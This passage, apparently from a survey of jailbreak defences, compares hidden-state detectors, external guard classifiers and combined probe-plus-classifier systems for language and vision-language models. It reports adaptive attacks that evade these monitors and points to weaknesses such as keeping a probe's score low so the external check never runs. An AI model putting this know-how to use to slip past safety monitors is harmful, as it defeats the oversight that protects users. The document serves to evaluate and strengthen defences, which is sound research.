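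This result also means that at most 14% of the attempts can have both succeeded and evaded detection. JRS-Rem makes a correction only above a threshold, and any attempt that obtained harmful output while staying below it would count toward the 14%.

However, the attack may have been too weak to reveal much. With no patch, HADES images of this type had an ASR of 84.9% without the defense and 12.4% with it. With the patch that ignored the defense, the figures were 79% and 12%, so the patches seem to have added little to the effect of the original images. This comparison is rough, because the figures without a patch come from a larger set of examples and each patch covered part of the picture. A single patch also had to work for all 100 requests, which gave the attacker less freedom than a separate image for each. The difference between 12% and 14% on 100 examples could easily be chance.

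Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard, a detector that uses the model's probabilities for the first output word rather than its hidden states. FlowGuard runs the model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral prompt, and on the two together. It then checks whether the three sets of probabilities are related as they are for harmless inputs, and flags inputs with anomaly scores above 0.5. The attacker could compute the model's gradients and knew how FlowGuard worked. Yeon and colleagues ran four versions of the attack, each giving more priority to evasion than the last.

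| Priority given to evasion | ASR | Anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| Low | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| High | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

None of the four versions combined a high ASR with a normal score. Some conflict between the two is likely with FlowGuard, because an image that gets a model to comply with text it would refuse alone must change the probabilities for the first word, and FlowGuard measures that change. HiddenDetect's score isn't tied to the attack's success in this way, since the model doesn't need a refusal signal to answer.

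The conflict may be milder than the table suggests. Yeon and colleagues report one AUROC for each version, but not how many attempts succeeded without being flagged. At medium priority, an AUROC of 0.781 means that the attack looked more normal than a harmless input in about 22% of comparisons, so some of the successful attempts may have passed. Linear interpolation between the last two rows would put ASR at about 12% where the AUROC crosses 0.5. The attacker also tried to match the average harmless input instead of targeting FlowGuard's decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in many tests of image classifiers that later failed.

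All three image tests favored the defense, whereas Zhang and colleagues' text attacks defeated HiddenDetect almost completely. Images may be harder to use against these defenses, but weak attacks are at least as good an explanation. Wei and colleagues' patches achieved little even with the defense off. The defenses' designers also ran the image tests themselves, while Zhang and colleagues were attacking their rivals' detectors.

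### Whether an image works on another model

An attacker who can't obtain a VLM's weights may optimize an image on a different model and hope that it transfers. In 2024, evidence suggested that this rarely worked for jailbreaks. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 open VLMs, in which images optimized against one or several models had little or no effect on others, apart from partial success between nearly identical models.

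Later work is less reassuring. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that optimized images can make leading commercial models misread what a picture shows. The result shows that an optimized image can influence a model whose weights the attacker has never seen, though misreading a picture is different from answering a harmful request.

Wei and colleagues took images optimized on LLaVA-1.5 and tested them on two other models. The images did well there, but HADES images without the optimization did about as well or better, so the success may not come from the optimization transferring.

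| Model | ASR with optimized images | ASR without optimization |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 84.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.4% | 31.7% |

Both sets combined generated pictures with lettering, and the typed requests were openly harmful. The optimized images therefore probably worked on the other models largely because they contained content that any VLM can read. Lettering and generated pictures don't depend on one model's weights, so they are more reliable for an attacker who knows little about the target.

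Evading a detector on an unseen model is even harder, because the low detector score has to transfer along with the harmful answer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, the text attack that halved one detector's recall barely affected a separate text classifier, whose recall fell from 0.625 to 0.600. This suggests that evasion can be specific to the detector the attacker targeted. None of these papers tested whether both effects of an image transfer to another VLM.

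## Detectors designed to resist an informed attacker

Two newer text detectors keep more of the pattern across layers that HiddenDetect loses by reducing it to a single total. Zhang and colleagues proposed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) in the June 2026 paper in which they defeated HiddenDetect. Derya and Sunar had proposed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) in May, after breaking JBShield. Both teams then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it and found it much harder to evade than the detectors they had broken, but there are reasons to think the attacks could have been stronger.

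### Ranks instead of distances

MTK starts with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and a quarter of the harmless ones sound dangerous. For each new prompt, the detector takes the hidden state at the final position in each layer and sorts the bank by distance from it. It then records the rank of the nearest harmless example. A rank of 1 means that the closest example in the bank is harmless.

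Suppose the bank has three harmless prompts (A, B and C) and two malicious ones (X and Y), and the model has three layers.

| Layer | Bank order for a recipe request | Rank | Bank order for a jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, Y, X | 1 | X, A, Y, B, C | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C, X, Y | 1 | X, Y, B, A, C | 3 |
| 3 | B, A, X, C, Y | 1 | A, X, B, C, Y | 1 |

The recipe request produces the sequence 1, 1, 1 and the jailbreak produces 2, 3, 1, so the two would be indistinguishable from the last layer alone. Zhang and colleagues report a similar shift in real jailbreaks, which tended to lie closer to malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20 and to move toward harmless ones after about layer 22.

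A single odd example in the bank could distort these ranks, so MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues write the average for $k$ neighbors as

$$r_l = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious examples that are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. The first term is the lowest value possible, and every malicious example mixed in among the neighbors raises the result. With two neighbors, the jailbreak's first layer has one malicious example ahead of A and two ahead of B, so its average rank is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

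Finally, an isolation forest scores the whole sequence of ranks. This standard outlier detector splits data at random points and scores each item by how few splits it takes to separate it from the rest. MTK trains the forest only on harmless sequences, so training requires no jailbreak examples. MTK's AUROC averaged 0.94 across ten existing attacks and four text models.

### MTK against its designers

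Small changes to a hidden state usually leave the order of the bank unchanged until the ranks suddenly jump, so the ranks give an attacker no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked MTK through three smooth quantities meant to track the ranks, and tried each at nine settings for how heavily the attack prioritized evasion. The table shows the results on Llama2-7B.

| Substitute | Average ASR | Average TPR | Lowest TPR | Highest estimated undetected success |
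|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Over all 27 settings, the TPR averaged 0.85 and the estimated undetected success rate was at most 0.19, compared with 0.78 for HiddenDetect on the same model. On Vicuna, where Zhang and colleagues report results only for the third substitute, MTK had a TPR of 0.85 and an estimated undetected success rate of 0.13.

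The average TPR somewhat overstates MTK's performance. In seven settings of the second substitute, at most 5% of the attacks obtained harmful output, and MTK flagged every one of them. Without those settings, the average is 0.80.

The limit of 0.19 is also uncertain because it comes from multiplying two rates, not from counting the attacks that both succeeded and evaded detection. In one setting, the ASR was 0.38 and the TPR was 0.52, so the detector missed 48% of attacks and the product was 0.18. The true rate could be as high as 0.38 if the detector missed every successful attack. An attacker could also try all 27 versions on the same request and keep whichever worked. The paper doesn't report how often at least one version did.

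The number of attacks in each setting is unclear. The general setup specifies 500, but 17 of the 18 TPRs for the first and third substitutes match rounded multiples of 1/21. If each setting had only about 21 attacks, a TPR of 0.76 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.53 to 0.92.

A bigger concern is that the comparison with HiddenDetect is uneven. HiddenDetect's attacker could lower the detector's actual score, but MTK's attacker lowered a different quantity and relied on the ranks to change with it, which is close to gradient masking.

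An attacker doesn't necessarily need the detector's gradient to search for attacks that evade it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a linear classifier on Vicuna's middle-layer hidden states. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The attacker searched by trial and error, checking candidates against the classifier exactly as a deployed system would, and the classifier blocked none of the resulting attacks. MTK's boundary is much more complicated than a linear one, so the same approach might fail against it, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt among harmless neighbors at every layer and still obtain harmful output.

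### An independent test without an attacker

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK's released code in November 2026. They did not adapt any attacks to it, but their results affect how to interpret the adaptive test. They set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged 24% of harmless prompts from real users of a chatbot on Llama2, 12% on Llama3, 27% on Mistral and 25% on Vicuna.

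Zhang and colleagues took the harmless prompts from Dolly in their comparison of adaptive attacks. The true positive rates of 0.76 on Llama2 and 0.85 on Vicuna may therefore come with false alarms on about a quarter of real traffic. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would also catch fewer of the adapted attacks, and nobody has measured how many fewer.

The choice of examples in the bank also matters. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the bank to improve detection of one family of attacks could worsen detection of others. In the original tests, 100 of the malicious examples came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests on which Zhang and colleagues based all their attacks. This overlap probably isn't the main reason for MTK's good results, because its AUROC against existing attacks was still 0.929 with malicious examples from a different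 collection and harmless ones from Dolly.

### A fingerprint of the refusal signal

RTV uses the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. For layer $l$ and token position $p$, it computes

$$F_{l,p} = \cos(r_l, h_l^{(p)})$$

where $r_l$ is the refusal direction at that layer and $h_l^{(p)}$ is the prompt's hidden state. Derya and Sunar used three layers of Llama-3-8B (18, 25 and 32) and the last five positions, which gives 15 numbers. They call this list the prompt's fingerprint, $f$.

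From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, RTV learns what fingerprints are normal for each group. Its score for a new prompt is the distance to the nearer group:

$$s_{\text{RTV}} = \min\left(D_M(f, \mu_+, \Sigma_+),\; D_M(f, \mu_-, \Sigma_-)\right)$$

Here $D_M$ is the same Mahalanobis distance that RCS uses, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance matrix of the harmless (+) or harmful (−) fingerprints.

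The covariance makes the detector sensitive to unusual combinations of values across layers. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, one for each of two layers, and harmless prompts average 0.3 on both, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.92. Prompts at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) are equally far from that average in straight-line distance. With the covariance included, the first is 1.02 from the harmless group and the second is 5.0 away, because the two layers' values normally rise and fall together. If both prompts were farther from the harmful group than from the harmless one, a detector using the threshold of 4.71 that Derya and Sunar obtained from their 200 prompts would pass the first and flag the second.

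RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither group. It lets plainly harmful requests through on purpose, since the model should refuse those by itself.

On 164 prompts built to evade JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, and 81% at a threshold meant to allow 1%. This was a static test for RTV, and an easy one, because Derya and Sunar had designed the detector after studying the fingerprints this same attack left. RTV also caught every prompt from five of nine older attacks, but only 58% of the prompts from a method that uses another language model to reword requests. Those prompts read naturally, and their fingerprints were close to those of harmless prompts. An attacker might do better with such prompts than with anything adapted to the detector.

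### Seven successes in a hundred

Derya and Sunar then ran two attacks with full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold, on 100 requests each. One obtained harmful output undetected on 4% of the requests and the other on 7%. By comparison, their attack on JBShield succeeded on 53.4% of the prompts for which it produced a candidate. If the two attacks on RTV used the same 100 requests, an attacker who tried both would have succeeded on between 7% and 11% of them.

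The stronger attack took about 515 search steps on average, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield, which took 40. Most attempts failed and ran to the step limit or close to it, which raised the average. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, about 4.6 times the JBShield average. Successful attempts with the weaker attack took about 71 steps, less than twice the JBShield average. The 13-fold difference mostly reflects how often the stronger attack failed, so it is a poor measure of the effort needed for requests where evasion was possible.

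The attack is also described inconsistently. In the text, it moves a prompt's fingerprint toward the harmless group, but the printed formula rewards moving away from that group. This could be a typographical error. If the code does the same, though, the attack was partly pushing fingerprints in the wrong direction, and a corrected version might succeed much more often than 7% of the time.

Even a corrected attack would test only one way past the detector. Both versions were meant to make prompts resemble harmless ones, but RTV also passes any prompt that resembles a plainly harmful request. The model would normally refuse such a prompt, but Chua and colleagues found that reworded requests could get harmful answers while the refusal signal stayed active.

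### Whether lowering refusal conflicts with looking harmless

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because the attacker's two goals conflict. To get an answer, the attacker has to push the hidden state at layer 18 away from the refusal direction, but to match a harmless fingerprint, they write, the attacker has to make it point along that direction. In their tests, about 95% of the attacks got the model to answer, but RTV flagged nearly all of them.

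This explanation is hard to square with what a refusal direction is. Models answer harmless prompts, so weakening refusal ought to make a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one. The measurements agree. At layer 18, harmless prompts had positive values, harmful prompts had negative ones, and the prompts that had beaten JBShield were near zero. Weakening refusal had moved them partway toward the harmless group. (By the paper's own definition, harmful prompts should have the higher values, so a sign seems to have flipped somewhere. The argument for a conflict may come from that.)

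A better explanation may be that the attacker has to control many related numbers at once. The prompts that were near zero at layer 18 had drifted back toward harmful values by layer 32, so a change at one layer didn't determine the values at later layers. An attacker has to get all 15 numbers into a normal combination while still obtaining harmful output. These two goals are difficult to achieve together but compatible, and a more capable attack could achieve both.

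The Mahalanobis distance itself offers little protection. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that when image classifiers were guarded by a simpler version that ignores correlations, attacks aimed at the detector's score evaded it between 97% and 100% of the time on three datasets. Derya and Sunar also note that Bailey and colleagues defeated Mahalanobis detectors on language models' raw hidden states, but they hope RTV's narrower measurements will hold up better. They point out that the earlier attack required direct control of the vectors entering the model, which someone typing text doesn't have.

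An attacker who supplies an image comes much closer to having that control. The adaptive tests of MTK and RTV used only text, so they provide the least evidence about the attacker who can adjust inputs most finely. MTK also works on VLMs, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on them only against existing image attacks. No independent team appears to have published an adaptive test of either detector, on text or images.

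### A guarantee for small changes

In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) tried to prove that a detector is robust instead of only testing it. The detector reads the vectors a model looks up for each token, not its middle layers. It updates a running state token by token, and training encourages each update to shrink the effect of earlier disturbances. If the disturbance starts at zero and each step halves it, then adds at most 0.1, the total can never exceed 0.2, however long the prompt is.

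The proof covers only a small linear classifier for toxic comments. At one size of change, smaller than a typo typically causes, it guaranteed that the decision would stay the same for 59% of the comments tested, compared with 41% without the shrinking condition.

The jailbreak detector has no such guarantee. In a test that made small changes directly to the vectors, none of 20 harmful prompts escaped detection, and their average score barely moved, from 3.681 to 3.675. This test revealed little, because the changes were far smaller than an attacker needs to make. When Thapliyal let an attacker replace whole words or pieces of words, an attacker who could only read the scores got 28 of 30 direct requests past the detector, and a white-box attacker got all 30 past it. Requests wrapped in standard jailbreak templates never escaped detection. Thapliyal didn't check whether the altered requests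 still obtained harmful answers.

### Retraining and random layers

Developers could also retrain a detector on attacks that get past it. There is little evidence on how well this works for hidden-state detectors, but there is more on retraining the protected model instead. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports tests against an attacker model that learned from scratch to jailbreak each defended model. Training the models to keep their internal activations consistent reduced the attacker's success rate from 94% to 1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 100% to 0% on Qwen3-8B. With 100 requests per model, the true rates after training could still be several percent.

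This defense lowers the attack success rate, while a detector reduces the share of successful attacks that go unnoticed, so the two could work together. But retraining the model changes its hidden states, so a detector fitted to the old model would need to be recalibrated.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a harm detector to guide a model's training and keeps updating the detector as the model changes. The resulting models gave few harmful answers under two standard attacks. According to the paper, neither attack was adapted to the defense, so the result doesn't show that the models are secure.

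A detector could also choose which layers to monitor at random for each request, so that an attacker can't know which ones to target. Most current detectors use fixed layers. *TrajGuard* (2026), which follows hidden states while the model writes its answer, selects its layers in advance, favoring those where a small random perturbation moves a jailbreak out of the region typical of malicious inputs. The paper treats this as a sign that a layer is sensitive to safety, but it could also mean that an attacker needs only a small change at that layer to evade detection.

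No adaptive test of random layer choice seems to be available. Random choice would probably help most if attacks suppressed the signal in only a few layers. HiddenDetect's failure suggests that attackers can do more, since they kept its total low across fourteen layers. An attacker who knows the possible layers can prepare for all of them, much as Carlini and Wagner eventually got past an image detector that relied on random variation.

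## Hidden-state detectors compared with external guard classifiers

An operator can also have a separate system check the image, the text or the finished answer. This system could be a model trained as a guard or a general chat model prompted to look for attacks. Some of these systems do far better than HiddenDetect at the strict thresholds a busy service needs. But an attacker who controls the image can fool them too.

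### What each check examines

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built from an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model. The guard can judge the user's image and text alone or together with the protected model's answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, names the type of hazard from a list of 13.

The guard did much better when it could read the answer. On Meta's own test set, it caught 62% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.2% of harmless ones, while it caught 92% of harmful answers and flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous prompts. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means.

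The other external checks work quite differently. The table describes the judges that Azov and colleagues used and the image checks as Zhang and colleagues ran them.

| Check | How it works | Does it need the protected model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Classifies the image and text, with or without the answer | Optional |
| General model as judge | Follows written instructions to label the input as an attack or not | No |
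| ECSO | Adds a written description of the image to the input, then has another model rate the harm in the answer | Yes |
| JailGuard | Makes eight altered copies of the input and measures how much the answers differ | Yes, to all eight copies |
| MirrorCheck | Captions the image, generates a new image from the caption and compares the two | No, but it needs a caption |
| CIDER | Removes noise from the image in stages and measures how its similarity to the text changes | No |
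| JailDAM | Compares the input with a stored memory of unsafe concepts | No |

MirrorCheck and CIDER are best suited to images with small, deliberate pixel changes. An image of harmful text doesn't need these changes, so CIDER's noise removal may have little to undo.

### Results at a fixed threshold

Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with several other detectors on 460 harmless images and 646 attack images, which consisted of 200 typographic jailbreaks from FigStep and 446 prompt injections. For the detectors that read hidden states, they chose thresholds meant to flag at most 0.1% of harmless images. They used JailGuard's published threshold, and the two judges output only yes or no. KCD is the nearest-neighbor version of RCS, and its figures are averages over three training runs.

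| Detector | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.11 | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge | 0.54 | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 0.64 | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 0.83 | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 0.85 | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.96 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| KCD on Phi-3.5 | 0.97 | 1% | 1% | 9% |

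HiddenDetect's F1 of 0.11 is compatible with its AUROCs of 0.8 to 0.99 in other image tests because F1 depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. Azov and colleagues set the image threshold using 1,000 harmless images, so two unusually high scores among them would have been enough to push it above the scores of nearly all the attacks. At that threshold, HiddenDetect flagged none of the 460 harmless test images and only about 6% of the attacks. It had failed in the same way on ordinary text attacks at an equally strict threshold.

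The threshold may not be the whole explanation. Most of the attack images were prompt injections, which need not ask for anything a model would refuse, so refusal words are a poor way to find them. But that can't explain why HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep images. It may simply be weak on FigStep, since Hua and colleagues had also found it little better than chance there. Azov and colleagues also misdescribe HiddenDetect as measuring distance from harmless reference points, although they report running its published code.

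F1 also favors detectors that flag many images, because more than half of the test images were attacks. Suppose a service receives a million images and 1,000 of them are attacks. At the rates in the table, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 would catch all 1,000 attacks but also flag about 106,000 harmless images. If the attacks came in the same mixture as in the test, GPT-4.1-Mini would catch about 740 of them. It would also flag about 2,200 harmless images, though this figure is rough because it is based on a single false alarm. Most operators would choose GPT-4.1-Mini despite its lower F1.

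SALLIE did better on Phi-3.5 when Azov and colleagues calibrated only its threshold. It then missed 16 of the 646 attacks and flagged none of the 460 harmless images, which beats both judges. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.8%. An operator would also have to know in advance which calibration works better for their model, since the simpler one did worse on Gemma-3.

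### Rankings and false alarms in a second comparison

HiddenDetect looks much stronger in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026. They measured AUROC using three sets of jailbreak images, made with lettering, generated pictures or both, and harmless images from MM-Vet. They then tested the detectors on harmless image-text pairs from the USB safety benchmark, chosen because models tend to refuse them unnecessarily.

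| Detector | AUROC, LLaVA | AUROC, Qwen-VL | Sensitive inputs flagged, LLaVA | Sensitive inputs flagged, Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.924 | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.928 | 0.878 | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| ECSO | 0.825 | 0.683 | 14.7% | 24.7% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.669 | 0.708 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| CIDER | 0.655 | 0.655 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| JailDAM | 0.627 | 0.593 | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| JailGuard | 0.547 | 0.809 | 44.5% | 23.6% |

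The two methods that read hidden states ranked first and second on both models. However, the comparison included no guard model such as Llama Guard and no modern general judge, and the attacks were poorly suited to testing MirrorCheck and CIDER. Zhang and colleagues designed MTK, and its reference examples included 50 sensitive inputs from USB, the same benchmark used for the false-alarm test. This shared source probably helps explain MTK's low false-alarm rates.

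Individual results also vary considerably between papers. On Qwen-VL, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.980 for HiddenDetect on FigStep's images, where Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.764 using the detector's original code and harmless images from the same source.

False alarms are a serious problem for HiddenDetect. On LLaVA it flagged almost a quarter of the sensitive but harmless inputs, and only 58% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, as the paper's general setup specifies, these figures imply that HiddenDetect caught only about a third of the attacks. The same calculation gives a slightly lower rate for MTK. Such low detection rates are hard to reconcile with both detectors' AUROCs above 0.9 on the same set of attacks, so the class sizes or thresholds may have differed from the general setup.

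External judges can be just as prone to false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDefend on text, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. It caught 99% of attacks but flagged 55% of harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, compared with 6% for HiddenDetect. SelfDefend's average AUROC stayed between 0.837 and 0.855 across the four text models it protected. HiddenDetect's average varied much more, probably because HiddenDetect's signal depends on the protected model's own safety training.

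An attacker might even want false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that altered images can make multimodal guards block ordinary requests.

### The cost of each check

A hidden-state detector can require very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's hidden-state values, takes about 377,000 operations per token to read all the layers of Gemma 3 27B. A separate guard with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

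Some hidden-state detectors take longer. Azov and colleagues found that HiddenDetect took about 0.42 seconds per image input. SALLIE took between 0.5 and 2 seconds, excluding image encoding. On Phi-3.5, the search for similar stored examples accounted for 1.7 of the 2 seconds. On Gemma-3, compressing the vectors cut the search time from about one second to less than 0.05 seconds, with nearly the same accuracy.

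JailGuard was the slowest, at about 12.9 seconds, because it has to wait for eight answers. A remote judge adds a network delay and the time to write its verdict. These measurements come from different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

### Guards against an informed attacker

An attacker with copies of the VLM and its hidden-state detector can measure an image's effect on both in one run. To do the same with an external guard, the attacker also needs the guard's weights, which the operator may be able to keep secret. Without them, the attacker has to learn about the guard from its decisions, or build a substitute and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the real guard.

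However, many guards are public. Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on 100 harmful conversations that included images, against an attacker with white-box access to the guard. The table shows how often the guard labeled these conversations safe.

| What the guard judged | No attack | Small pixel changes | Unlimited pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 21% | 70% | 82% |
| The answer, alongside the prompt | 6% | 22% | 27% |

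The guard offered little protection, even against small changes, when it judged only the prompt. It was much more robust when it judged the answer, because most of the evidence was then in text that changes to the pixels could not alter.

A parallel test on text indicates that this protection comes from the attacker's limited control over what the protected model writes, not from the guard being inherently hard to fool when it judges answers. When the attacker could change only the prompt, the guard passed 30% of harmful answers, up from 16% without an attack. When the attacker could also add text to the answer, the guard passed 75%. A jailbreak can include instructions about how to phrase the answer, but making a model produce one exact string is much harder.

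An operator could go further and give the guard only the written answer. The pixels could then affect the guard only by changing the answer. Chi and colleagues recommend adding text-only checks for a similar reason. But some answers look harmless out of context. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past a classifier that read only outputs by having the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones. They responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Disguising answers also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively.

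Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability because the attacker knew the harmful answer in advance. That knowledge favors the attacker, but a stronger attack with the same knowledge might succeed more often. The 2024 test also covered only one guard, so its results may not apply to successors such as Llama Guard 4.

None of the studies described here tested a hidden-state detector and an external guard against the same adaptive image attack, so they can't establish which is harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues aimed none of their adaptive text attacks at a guard model. Gan and colleagues' hidden-state detector still caught 90% of images from an informed attacker, while Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 18% to 30% of Chi and colleagues' images when it judged prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Gan and colleagues' attacker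 was also trying to get a harmful answer from the VLM, while Chi and colleagues' attacker only had to make the guard output "safe". Many of the images that fooled the guard might have produced no harmful answer.

### Whether two systems are harder to beat

Chi and colleagues point out that a guard adds protection because the attacker must get past both it and the protected model's safety training at the same time. The same argument applies to combining a guard with a hidden-state detector, since a single image would have to elicit a harmful answer, keep the hidden states looking normal and get past a guard with different weights. Pixel changes that help with one of these goals could easily interfere with another. The text attack in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* is some evidence for this, since it halved one hidden-state detector's recall but barely affected a separate classifier.

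A second system helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. On the 200 FigStep images, GPT-4.1-Mini missed about 66 and SALLIE on Gemma-3 missed about 48, so a service that used both could have missed between 0 and 48, depending on how many of their misses overlapped. Adding HiddenDetect at its strict threshold would not have helped, because it missed all 200. Using two systems also produces more false alarms unless both flag the same harmless inputs.

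Hidden-state detectors and external guards probably share some errors. Llama Guard 3 Vision started from the weights of a Llama 3.2 vision model, so an image that misleads that model's encoder may also mislead the guard's. Developers also tend to train detectors on similar collections of attacks, which may leave the same gaps. Attack images sometimes transfer to models they were not made for. In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025), an image made against one open model also worked on nine others, with a 44.3% success rate. This is considerably more transfer than the 2024 tests on open VLMs found.

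The most direct evidence on the other side comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers of different sizes. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers.

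This supports pairing a hidden-state detector with a guard instead of using two guards. But nobody had designed the exchanges to defeat this pair. An attacker who knows both systems can search for inputs that both miss, and such inputs may exist even if the two rarely make the same mistake on ordinary attacks.

### Combined systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's system puts the probe first. In the version Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads the model's hidden states throughout each exchange, including while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a fairly low threshold, an external classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score combines the two:

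$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, for example, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. A low score from one part can therefore offset a high score from the other, which can't happen in a system that blocks whenever either part flags the input.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran an external classifier on every exchange. However, at the same overall refusal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

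Anthropic then offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No jailbreak got it to answer all eight at that level. An earlier system with two external classifiers had five such failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two, so the single failure doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. The result is still impressive for a system that takes so little compute to run. But the participants used an ordinary interface without access to the weights, so they could not compute gradients as Zhang and colleagues did.

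In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a similar combination on requests related to cyberattacks. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every position in the input. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores, and has a Gemini model with written instructions judge the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to that model gave a lower error rate than using either part alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google drew on these findings when deploying probes in public versions of Gemini.

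The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of existing jailbreak attacks, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 8.7%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues call the second test adaptive red teaming, but it was closer to a static test because the rewriting model made one attempt per request and got no feedback from the probe. They acknowledge that their methods "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

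Both companies save money by not running the expensive external model on most requests, which weakens the argument that an attacker has to evade two systems. If an attack keeps the probe's score low enough, the external model never examines it. The attacker still has to meet a stricter standard than with a probe alone. Under Anthropic's thresholds, the score has to stay below a level that about one in twenty harmless exchanges exceed, including while the model writes its answer. Running both systems on every request would force the attacker to evade both, but it would cost much more.

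Cunningham and colleagues report no tests with images, and the cyberattack datasets that Kramár and colleagues describe contain only text. The order of the probe and the external model could matter more for a VLM, because the probe decides whether to call the external model and shares its computation with the protected model. An attacker who can adjust pixels would therefore have the finest control over that decision.
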